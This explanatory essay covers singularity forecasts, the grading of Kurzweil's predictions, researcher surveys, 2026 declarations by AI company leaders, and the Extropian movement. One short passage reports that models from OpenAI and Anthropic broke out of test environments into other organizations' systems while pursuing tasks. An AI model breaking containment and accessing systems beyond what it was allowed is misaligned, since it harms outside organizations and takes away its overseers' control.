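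Measuring the feedback loop between AI and AI research would take more than measuring the speed of progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the gain in research productivity from better AI, the part of that gain that reaches the next system, the rising difficulty of improvement, and the delay before a better system speeds up research again. People can stay heavily involved without breaking the loop if they check and use AI's contributions efficiently, so the number of people still at work and the share of code that AI writes are poor guides to the strength of the feedback. A strong loop that takes a year to complete could also look weak in twelve months of data.

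Some of the missing numbers would be easy to get. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly assigned computing budgets to see how much slower they work with less. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying both labour and computing between teams, which they accept would be expensive. Their cheapest suggestion is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. The answers would still be opinions, but they would concern the trade-off between labour and computing, which largely determines whether AI researchers could keep accelerating on a fixed supply of chips.

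## Dated forecasts and expert surveys

METR measured how fast one company's models were improving, but that doesn't show when machines will surpass people or what will happen then. Several of the singularity's best-known advocates have predicted years for those events. One deadline passed 25 years ago, and two more fall before the end of 2030.

### The best-known dates

The table adds the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated when computers would match the processing power of the brain, to the writers discussed earlier.

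| Forecaster | Forecast | State in December 2026 | Could an outsider judge it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | an ultraintelligent machine is "more probable than not" within the twentieth century | nobody built one | yes, because no machine came close |
| Moravec, 1988 | hardware equal to the brain in supercomputers by 2010 and personal computers by 2030 | computers have reached the speed he named | yes for the speed, no for equality with the brain |
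| Vinge, 1993 | "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030" | four years left | no, he gave no test for the event |
| Moravec, 1998 | hardware equal to the brain "available in cheap machines in the 2020s" | roughly met, by his estimate of the brain | yes for the speed, no for equality with the brain |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029" (his wording in 2010) | open | yes, under the rules of a bet he made in 2002 |
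| Kurzweil, 2005 | the singularity, "a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability", in 2045 | open | only for the amount of hardware |

Good's forecast is the only one here that has clearly failed. The failure is weak evidence against his judgment, because he wrote "more probable than not", which could mean as little as a 51% chance.

Moravec's hardware forecasts have held up well. In 1988 he put the brain at about 10 trillion calculations per second, and supercomputers passed that speed in the early 2000s. In 1998 he raised his estimate to 100 trillion, which graphics cards launched at about $2,000 now exceed. Nobody knows whether either estimate of the brain's speed is right. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop where most participants accepted Moravec's view that hardware as powerful as the brain was ten to forty years away. One minority thought the largest computers of the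 day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while another thought they might be short by a factor of ten billion.

Vinge named specific years because he didn't want his forecast of "thirty years" to keep sliding forward. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results within thirty years. Vinge did not, however, define the event as precisely as its dates.

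The forecasts that an outsider can judge are about computer speed and typed conversation. Either kind could come true without what Vinge would call a singularity.

### Grading Kurzweil

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* also contains a long list of predictions for 2009 and 2019. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded the 147 he counted for 2009 and found 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. His admirers usually quote the combined share of the first two groups, 86%.

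Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted graders who had no stake in the result. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he divided Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to mark each one true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. A second group marked them through Youtopia, a website that awarded points for volunteer work. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 statements about 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* lists the results.

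| Graders | Predictions | Right | In between | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 78% entirely, 8% essentially | 12% partially correct | 2% |
| Nine volunteers, 2013 | 172 for 2009 | 42% true or weakly true | about 12% undecided | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers, 2013 | 172 for 2009 | 30% true or weakly true | about 13% undecided | 57% |
| 34 volunteers, 2020 | 105 for 2019 | 24% true or weakly true | 10% undecided | 67% |

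Kurzweil's leniency about dates explains only a little of the gap between his score and the volunteers'. He rated twelve predictions "essentially correct" because he expected them to come true within a year or two, arguing that he had forecast by decade. If all twelve are counted as wrong, his score is still 78%, nearly twice the first volunteers' figure.

The wording of the predictions explains more of the disagreement about their accuracy. Kurzweil had predicted that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this correct, citing music players worn on sleeves and a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. Someone who thinks "embedded" means built in would mark it false. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. He counted the printer on a person's desk to get close to a dozen,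 and expected to pass that number soon by counting each processor core as a computer. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* makes a similar complaint about his wording and discusses an earlier self-assessment in which he counted 102 of 108 predictions as entirely or essentially correct.

The score also depends on how the graders divide the text. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, which gives the passage a score of 50% even though its only interesting claim was wrong. Dividing the text can also lower his score, because a grader can count four mistakes instead of one when three predictions depend on a fourth that fails.

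The volunteers weren't neutral graders either. Many came from LessWrong, a forum whose members are very interested in AI and forecasting, and some may not have known which products were already on sale. Commenters there suggested showing the graders Kurzweil's reasons and seeing how many marks changed, which would help separate mistakes about the facts from disagreements about wording. The two groups' scores for the same 172 statements differ by 12 points, so a difference of a few points means little, but both scores are far below 86%.

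Kurzweil has since made a stronger claim. AI for Good, a United Nations programme, quotes him as saying that 86% of the predictions "were correct to the year". His 2010 document doesn't support this, because in it he defends the late ones by pointing out that he had never specified years.

Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse than those for 2009. The graders agreed unanimously on five statements, all of which they judged false. Most of these concerned convincing virtual reality or three-dimensional phone calls. The graders gave their best mark to the prediction that an underclass would still exist. Armstrong had asked them to judge the world of 2019, and within months the pandemic had moved most meetings and lessons online. Kurzweil had predicted this shift, so a grader judging the world of mid-2020 would have given him credit for a change the pandemic caused.

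Armstrong called Kurzweil an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment", and thought that a score of even 30% was much better than chance. The claim about chance is hard to check, because nobody can say what score chance would produce on such a mixed list. It would be fairer to compare Kurzweil's predictions with other people's from 1999, graded in the same way.

### The bet with Kapor

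The 2029 forecast has much stricter terms. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass a Turing test by the end of that year. The stake is $20,000, which goes to a charity of the winner's choice. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out the rules:

- Three judges each hold typed interviews with one computer and three people, for two hours per candidate, or 24 hours in all.
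- The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human.
- The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people.
- A committee of three chooses the judges and settles the details. Kurzweil and Kapor each have a seat or name someone to fill it, and those two members choose the third.

The ranking rule is strict. If the judges couldn't tell the computer from the people and ranked everyone at random, the computer would meet this condition only 56% of the time. Each session has at least three such trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer has to pass. With random ranking, it would pass at least two out of three 59% of the time and all three only 18% of the time. Kurzweil has an advantage, though, because he can call for more than one session before the deadline and needs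 to win only once.

In *Bet 1*, Kapor (2002) argued that people learn mainly from having bodies, senses and emotions. He said much of this knowledge has never been written down, so a machine can't get it from books, and a clever judge could expose the machine by asking about ordinary human experience. Kurzweil replied that a machine would need human-level intelligence to pass a properly designed test and couldn't do it with tricks alone.

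Language models have weakened Kapor's argument, because they learned mostly from text and can talk convincingly about experiences they have never had. *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) reported that two models had persuaded people they were human. In the best-known experiment, which Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen published in 2025, judges chatted with a person and a machine for five minutes and then decided which was human. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time. That result would not win the bet, because a model that keeps up an invented life story for five minutes may still contradict itself in the second hour.

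The bet is still open. Barnett (2020) posted a question about it, *By 2029 will a computer have passed the Turing test?*, on the forecasting site Metaculus. In October 2025, 525 forecasters there gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. On a related question about when an AI would first pass a long test with well-informed and hostile judges, the median forecast was May 2029, which implies only a little more than an even chance by the end of 2029. The second question had 175 forecasters and different rules, so the two answers don't strictly contradict each other, but the chance clearly depends on how hard the judges try.

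In a film Kurzweil made, the computer fails in 2029, which would lose him the bet, but passes in 2033. He argues that his vision would still have been "essentially correct". That is reasonable when comparing his prediction with Kapor's, since Kapor doubted that a computer would pass within their lifetimes. It also means that Kurzweil wouldn't see losing the bet as evidence against his theory.

A more recent bet doesn't need judges. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms on which the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if American output per person, after inflation, grows by at least 15% in a single year before the end of 2033. The bet measures growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession won't count. At those odds MacAskill's side breaks even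 if the chance of winning is 20%, so they could take the bet without thinking such growth likely. The bet tests one possible effect of an intelligence explosion, and machines could become far more capable without the economy growing that fast by 2033.

### Is AI always twenty years away?

Researchers later studied Platt's complaint to Vinge. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that more than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years ahead. They also concluded that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts.

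Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, showed in 2016 that the second conclusion came from a spreadsheet error. The published data didn't divide people into experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority. They accepted the correction, which doesn't affect the 15-to-25-year pattern. However, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cautions that the pattern comes from a limited dataset.

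It also fits the famous forecasts badly. Good's deadline, the end of the twentieth century, was 35 years away when he wrote, and Kurzweil's two dates were 30 and 40 years away when he set them. Kurzweil hasn't moved either date since, so the first is now three years away.

### What AI researchers expect

Surveys show the forecast dates for advanced AI getting closer. AI Impacts has asked people who publish at leading AI conferences when there will be an even chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the number of respondents in each round.

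| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

All these dates assume that science continues without major disruption. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gave a preliminary date of 2059 for the second round. A fourth round, in 2024, had 1,580 respondents, and AI Impacts summarized their view of advanced AI as "sooner than we thought".

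The 2023 survey also shows how much the answer depends on the question. Some researchers estimated when machines would be able to carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, while others estimated this for every *task*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives an even chance by 2116 for occupations, 69 years later than the 2047 date for tasks. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The respondents may have pictured something different when they read about jobs, perhaps a surgeon or a priest. Quoting only the 2047 date gives a false impression of what researchers believe.

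Neither question is about a singularity. Human-level AI is at most the starting point for Good's intelligence explosion, and someone who expects human-level AI in 2047 may think progress will then speed up, continue as before or stall.

AI Impacts has asked one question that comes close to Good's argument. It supposes that AI systems do nearly all research and development, and describes a feedback loop that could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In 2016 machine-learning researchers rated the chance that this argument is broadly correct:

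| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% |

Counting each answer as the midpoint of its range gives an average of about 43%. Half of the respondents gave the argument at least a roughly even chance, so it was a respectable minority view among specialists in 2016, when few of them expected it to be tested soon. AI Impacts asked again in 2022 and 2023, and the answers were still split near the middle.

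Because the question doesn't specify how to measure technological progress, two researchers could both answer "likely" and later disagree about whether progress had become ten times faster. The question also covers only what would follow if AI did nearly all the research, so someone who thinks this will never happen could still call the argument correct.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds researchers still divided about whether an intelligence explosion is possible and when it might come. It defines an explosion as AI developing better AI "faster and better than the last time", which leads to exponential growth in capabilities. But if each generation arrives faster than the last and improves more, growth is faster than exponential. If exponential growth is enough to count as an explosion, anyone who accepts the usual charts of exponential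 AI progress already accepts most of the definition. Researchers may therefore disagree partly about what the term means.

### Forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts (AI scientists, economists and policy researchers) and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on short-range questions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results of the survey held between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median panellist sees an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If it does arrive by then, the median forecast year is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

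The panel's overall chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%, because it gives a one-in-five chance that AGI won't arrive this century. A headline such as "experts expect AGI in 2050" would therefore be misleading. The panel's definition is also demanding, since a system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute uses the panel's own agreement as the test, so it has at least specified who decides, which Vinge never did.

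*Introducing LEAP*, an earlier account of the same panel, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI compressing years of research into days or weeks, and a 28% chance of slow progress. A commenter who had read the underlying report argued that the institute had "quite significantly misreported" the answers. The rapid scenario is closer to an intelligence explosion than most outcomes such panels consider, but it also requires AI to write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and find new cures for cancer. If AI sped up research that much but could not write such novels, the outcome would be hard to classify.

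There are also general reasons not to rely heavily on these numbers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that optimists may be more likely to go into AI research, and that even the best-informed experts have no record of predicting AGI, because it has never arrived. Their accuracy can be checked only on other questions.

### What a record leaves open

A forecaster can get a perfect record by choosing easy questions. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan a score of 100%, and explains that Caplan mostly makes very conservative predictions and bets against people who have made rash ones. Kurzweil's list is full of claims that most people in 1999 would have thought unlikely, so his 42% may have taken more insight than Caplan's 100%. Kurzweil's record is still a good reason to distrust the precision of his forecasts. The scores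 volunteers gave him fell from 42% for predictions ten years ahead to 24% for those twenty years ahead, and he made his forecast for 2029 thirty years ahead.

This is much weaker evidence about the law of accelerating returns. Most of the failed predictions concerned what people would buy and use, and three-dimensional phone calls could have flopped even if computing had become cheap on schedule. The price of computing is a better test of the law, and after 2005 it fell much more slowly than Kurzweil's formula predicted. Winning the bet with Kapor wouldn't show that his reasoning for the date was right either, because the software that now comes closest to passing the Turing test wasn't built by copying the brain.

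Good's missed deadline also does not weaken his argument, because none of its steps includes a date. Someone who believed in 1999 that machine designers would improve on themselves without limit could consistently still believe it in 2001.

Accuracy about the next year also doesn't show who is right about the next thirty. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The two groups forecast 2025 about equally well, and the second group's small advantage could easily be chance. Some people with very different long-range dates agree about how quickly AI will master the next set of tests but disagree about how much a system that has mastered them will change the world outside the tests. The 2025 test scores couldn't show who was right about those wider effects.

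## Declarations that the singularity has begun, and studies of those who believe in it

Kurzweil's date for the singularity is still 19 years away, but between June 2025 and November 2026 four leaders of AI companies said that it had begun or was close. Their testimony is worth hearing because they see new models before outsiders do, though they also sell those models. In their announcements, they were much clearer about when the singularity began than about what it is.

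### What the speakers announced

The first of these declarations came from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay published on 10 June, Altman (2025) wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The essay mixes all three meanings of "singularity". The event horizon is a metaphor for the limit of prediction. The mechanism is Good's, with AI tools now helping people build better AI. Altman calls this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguishes it from a system that rewrites its own code without people. Like Kurzweil, he describes history as a single smooth exponential.

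These ideas conflict, much as Yudkowsky said the strong versions do. A smooth exponential has no horizon to cross. Altman also forecasts that AI will produce novel insights in 2026 and that people will still swim in lakes in the 2030s, which someone past a prediction horizon shouldn't be able to do. The first forecast has held up well, at least in mathematics, which is a reason to doubt that anyone had crossed such a horizon by June 2025.

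Altman gives little evidence beyond scientists' reports that AI makes them two or three times as productive. He comes close to naming a threshold when he imagines doing "a decade's worth of research in a year", but he presents this as something that may happen later.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, closed Google's developer conference on 19 May 2026 by predicting that people will look back and realize they "were standing in the foothills of the singularity", according to *Google talks 'singularity'*. He afterwards explained to Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that the singularity, in his interpretation, "means the era that we're in". Under that definition, the claim that the singularity has begun can't be false. The definition also doesn't fit his metaphor, since being in the foothills implies that the singularity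 is still ahead.

His evidence was that AI agents and coding tools had started to work properly and that AI was speeding up parts of science and mathematics. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that he expects artificial general intelligence around 2030, possibly in 2029, and so far sees only "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make engineers more productive. He therefore seems to have meant that a great change was near. A month later he repeated the foothills line at Stanford. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he expected people to recognize it in ten years.

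Elon Musk, whose businesses include the AI developer xAI, posted "We are in the Singularity" on 22 July. He was replying to someone else's list of recent events. The list, reprinted in 华尔街见闻's *奥特曼马斯克豪言：我们已进入奇点！AGI加速窗口已至*, has three advances in mathematics, including a counterexample to the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture, and two items about AI finding or exploiting security flaws. The mathematics is impressive, but five events chosen from about three months can't show that the pace has changed without an earlier period for comparison. Musk had also been saying the same thing since at least January, as Marcus points out in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, and everything on the list happened after that.

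Altman returned to the subject in an episode of the podcast *Relentless* that came out on 25 July. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said. "This is the moment." He recalled that he and his colleagues used to discuss such things at lunch without being serious, but the published extracts contain no definition. Reporters supplied their own:

- For ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), AI had become able to improve itself.
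- For Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, AI had surpassed people.
- For Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, people could no longer predict how the technology would advance.
- For The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, people could no longer keep up with how quickly AI improves itself.

Any of these could be true while the others are false.

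Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the most detailed case, in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October. "The singularity is here," he told economists, bankers and policymakers. The published text, in *Import AI 477* (Clark 2026), describes the singularity as a time when AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. This is accelerating change, and Clark again defined the singularity by the rate of scientific and technological progress in a later issue of his newsletter. Earlier in 2026, according to Wisdom of Crowds, he had said that, if pressed, he would name 2028 as the year recursive self-improvement arrives. He apparently thinks the singularity has begun about two years before AI starts designing its own successors.

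Clark cites proposed solutions to famous mathematical problems, viruses that researchers designed with AI, drugs already in trials, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment. He says Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. He thinks it especially important that one technology underlies all of this. That is a good reason to expect the advances to spread to other fields, but a list of results doesn't measure how fast science as a whole is moving. He also quotes Vinge's prediction that progress will be much more rapid "when greater-than-human intelligence drives progress". His examples don't show that this condition has been met, because people chose most of the problems and did part of the work.

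Musk announced the singularity again on 22 November. "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity," he wrote, as worded in the headline of El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). Two days earlier, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge had announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The claim was still unverified when Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported on it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied to Musk that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours.

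| Date | Speaker | Words | Closest meaning | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2025 | Altman | "past the event horizon" | all three, mixed | none |
| 19 May 2026 | Hassabis | "in the foothills of the singularity" | the approach to human-level AI | none |
| 22 July 2026 | Musk | "We are in the Singularity" | unclear | none |
| 25 July 2026 | Altman | "in the singularity" | unclear | none |
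| 17 October 2026 | Clark | "The singularity is here" | accelerating change | people find it hard to keep up |
| 22 November 2026 | Musk | "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived" | superhuman intelligence, the starting point for Good and Vinge | none |

### How much self-improvement counts?

Business Insider asked several researchers about Altman's July claim, and Shivam's *AI singularity explained* includes their answers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, didn't think the threshold had been met and doubted that Altman thought so either. In June, Altman had said that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028, so if the singularity requires AI to do the research, it is almost two years away by his own timetable.

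The philosopher Nick Bostrom saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but thought current systems lacked the ability to go on learning. He said working with one is like having a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job. His view is close to what Altman meant by "larval" and Hassabis by "soft". People who say the singularity has begun and people who deny it mostly agree that AI helps researchers build better AI and that people still run the process, but they disagree about whether that is enough to be called the singularity.

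Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, told Business Insider that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity". He is right if the word means an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon. But Kurzweil says that technical progress too fast for unenhanced people to follow will mark the event, and Clark defines it similarly. Against them, Yampolskiy is only stating a preference for a different definition. A better objection to Clark would be that progress isn't yet fast enough, but Yampolskiy and Clark would then both have to say how fast is enough.

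In *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, Riemer and Peter (2026) of the University of Sydney take the stricter view that today's models don't improve themselves at all. Training fixes a model's internal settings, and using the model doesn't change them. A better model needs another training run, with new data, a great many chips and people to start it.

This rules out a single model that becomes more intelligent as it runs, but Good's argument doesn't depend on one. His ultraintelligent machine designs *another* machine, which could also have fixed settings. The improvement would happen from one generation to the next, and training time would slow it without stopping it. The need for people to start each training run is a stronger objection, though their role could shrink gradually, with no obvious moment when it ended.

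Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, accepts that AI which helps improve AI is "slowly arriving". He told Live Science that using tools to make better tools is as old as flint, and that programmers have done it since the first compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions a machine can run. His examples show that such a loop can run for a very long time without an explosion, but not that every such loop will.

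Faster product releases have also served as evidence. According to figures from *Forbes* in Shivam's article, Claude Opus 4 came out 444 days after Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic's next leading model followed 186 days later, and the one after that 73 days later, so each gap was about 40% of the one before. The gaps have averaged about 60 days in 2026. Had they kept shrinking at the earlier rate, infinitely many models would have come out within seven weeks of the last of these releases. The company also decides what to release and when to call it a new version, so the gaps are weak evidence of capability even while they are shrinking.

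### Intelligence without a ladder

Riemer and Peter also object to the idea that machines could "surpass" human intelligence, because people and machines can't be ranked on a single scale. AI drafts contracts better than nearly everyone but fails badly at some things any child can do. They think people miss this because the systems talk as we do, which tempts us to imagine a mind behind the text.

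The objection counts against Musk's November post, in which he declares superintelligence on the basis of mathematics. It also poses a problem for Chalmers's levels of machine intelligence, which need a single scale. It is weaker against the feedback loop, because a machine that was hopeless at many tasks that children can do, but better than people at AI research, could still build a better successor.

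Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, complained that none of the speakers had defined the singularity. This was fair to Altman and Musk, but Hassabis had offered an interpretation, though not a useful one, and Clark had not yet given his lecture. Marcus then tried several definitions and found that AI met none of them. He argued that people haven't merged with machines, which is how he understands Kurzweil's version, that they can still see some way into the future, and that no system comes near Good's machine, which would far surpass every person in every intellectual activity.

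For the last of these he used a list of ten tasks from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. The tasks include writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay and making a Nobel-caliber discovery. By Marcus's count, AI can do no more than two. Even if he has undercounted by several, a machine that fails one of them doesn't meet Good's definition. This counts against any claim that such a machine exists, but Altman, Hassabis and Clark haven't made that claim.

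Marcus also points out that companies that boasted of replacing staff with AI have quietly been hiring again. This is evidence about how useful AI is at work, but firms could rehire people even early in an intelligence explosion, especially if AI were improving fastest at AI research.

### Would anyone notice?

According to The Week, Bostrom compared the singularity to falling into a black hole. A traveller who crosses the event horizon can never return, but finds that "everything still seems the same as before". Ordinary life in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the singularity hasn't started.

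The lack of a noticeable change isn't evidence that the singularity has begun, either. Physicists can calculate where a black hole's horizon is, even if crossing it feels uneventful. For a simple, non-rotating black hole, the horizon lies about three kilometres from the centre for every solar mass. Nobody has a corresponding formula for AI, so Bostrom's comparison explains how people could miss the crossing but doesn't help them find out whether they have.

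The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks people will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight. He told Live Science that every point on an exponential curve seems critical to someone at that point, which again reflects the curve's lack of a knee. Altman made almost the same point in 2025 to reassure readers that living through the change would feel manageable. If progress follows one smooth exponential, as Altman wrote, its shape can't support his later claim that "this is the moment".

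Some people see a loss of human control as the sign of the singularity. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into other organizations' systems. James Barrat, who found Good's late note about extinction, told Business Insider that he agreed with Altman, because AI had already "slipped from our control". But Barrat has spent years warning about the singularity, whereas Altman expects it to be "hugely positive".

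Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a real singularity would also need AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself. The models in OpenAI's incident were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. Jackson's reading of the incident is better than Barrat's, but he adds conditions that Good's argument doesn't require, because a machine could design better machines while following its owners' instructions.

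Marcus says that people could still switch AI off if they wanted to, and that they don't because of greed. But they may be able to stop only by acting together. In July more than 1,100 researchers at AI companies asked governments to prepare ways of slowing development. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", according to Shivam. Competition between companies causes this problem, which could also arise with ordinary technology.

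### What an interested witness is worth

Crowcroft told Live Science that Musk and the AI companies are "talking nonsense just to keep the hype afloat". They do have a motive, since a company that has supposedly brought about the most important event in history will find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. Hassabis used his line to close more than two hours of product announcements.

A speaker's motive weakens the testimony but doesn't make it false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the head of an AI company would announce the singularity with a probability of 90% if it had begun and 60% if it hadn't. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that it had begun should raise that to about 14% after one announcement, and to 36% after four independent ones. If all four speakers were repeating the same idea for the same reason, the last three announcements would add almost nothing.

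The motives behind these statements differ. Hassabis told Axios that he used terms that were "a little bit provocative" because he wanted governments and economists to prepare. His phrase is therefore a poor description of the evidence, but calling for more safety rules doesn't obviously help sell software. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that most AI companies depend on, has as much to gain from enthusiasm about AI as anyone. He said in March that artificial general intelligence had in effect already been achieved, but according to The Week he later dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up". Marcus, on the other side of the dispute, has a bet on slow progress.

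Clark discusses his own position more openly than the others. He describes himself as both a narrator of events in AI and one of the people causing them, and says he tries to be clear about his "own culpability". Readers can reasonably give weight to what he knows from inside Anthropic, such as how much code its researchers write and what unreleased models can do. METR later found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which supports his general point that progress has sped up. But access to unreleased models gives him no special authority on what the word "singularity" should mean.

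Some critics worry more about reassurance than exaggeration. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi thanked Altman for publishing his thoughts but accused him of trying to convince readers that everything will be fine, when in Zvi's view it won't be by default. The complaint concerns what will happen if a singularity has begun, and leaves open whether one has.

### From the Extropians to Singularity University

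The speakers' vocabulary came from a small movement that had been discussing the singularity since the late 1980s. The philosopher Max More and the lawyer Tom Bell started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. Its readers, the Extropians, were mostly libertarian and optimistic about technology, and hoped to live much longer and improve their own minds. Robin Hanson, Bostrom and Yudkowsky took part in their email discussions. In 1991 an Extropian who called himself Mark Plus coined "Singularitarian" for someone who believes in the singularity.

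The Extropians made differing forecasts. When Hanson gathered replies to Vinge's essay in 1998, More argued that economic and social constraints would slow the change, and others doubted that a prediction horizon made sense.

In 2000 Yudkowsky's *Singularitarian Principles* made Singularitarianism a cause as well as a belief, describing the singularity as a secular event, possible and good for the world, that people should work to bring about. The same year he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, at first to make the singularity happen sooner. Within eight months he began to worry that a highly intelligent machine wouldn't automatically be good, and the institute turned to the problem of making such machines safe.

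From 2006 the institute held the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference that began at Stanford. Speakers at the first summit included Kurzweil and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who was sceptical of Kurzweil's timetable. Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded a separate body, Singularity University, which opened in 2009 at a NASA research centre in California. It taught entrepreneurs and executives about technologies it expected to grow exponentially, but despite its name it didn't grant degrees.

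The two organizations used the word "singularity" differently. Singularity University taught accelerating change, while the people at the institute, who were the most concerned with Good's argument, worried about an intelligence explosion. They gave up the word in December 2012, when the institute sold the summit and its own name to the university. A month later the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

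The movement also directly influenced the companies whose leaders made the declarations. Hassabis spoke at the 2010 summit, the year he co-founded DeepMind, and met one of its first investors, Peter Thiel, through the same circle. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in artificial general intelligence and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Musk co-founded OpenAI with Altman, and Clark worked there before co-founding Anthropic. So the four speakers did not independently examine the evidence and arrive at the same word.

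### Heaven, the end of the world and AI

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the fullest study of the movement's religious side in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He compared popular books by Moravec, Kurzweil and other AI researchers with Jewish and Christian apocalypses, ancient texts that claim to reveal how the present world will end. He also spent time with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec worked, and studied residents of the online world Second Life, some of whom hoped to copy their minds into computers.

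Geraci found the same pattern in ancient apocalypses and modern books about AI. In the apocalypses, believers feel like strangers in a world divided between good and evil. They expect God to replace it with a perfect one, where they will live in purified bodies. In the AI books, the division is between the mind and the failing body that confines it. The perfect world belongs to machine intelligence, and people enter it by moving their minds from their bodies into computers. Evolution, rather than God, guarantees that this will happen. Geraci also argued that such promises bring AI researchers prestige and help them win funding.

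The comparison is convincing for Moravec and Kurzweil, who both wrote at length about escaping death. It fits less well with Good's argument or Solomonoff's equations, neither of which involves purified bodies or a place for anyone in a new world. Since Geraci concentrated on writers with large hopes, his study can't show how common those hopes are among people who expect a singularity. Kurzweil rejects religious readings of his work and says his predictions come from data on the growth of computing.

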